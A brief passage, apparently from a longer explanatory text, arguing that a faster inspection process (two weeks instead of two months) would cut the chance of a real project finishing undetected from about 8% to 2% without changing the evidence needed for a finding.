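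The inspector could also move faster. If the same steps took two weeks instead of two months, the chance that a real project would finish in the meantime would fall from about 8% to 2%, with no change in the evidence needed for a finding.
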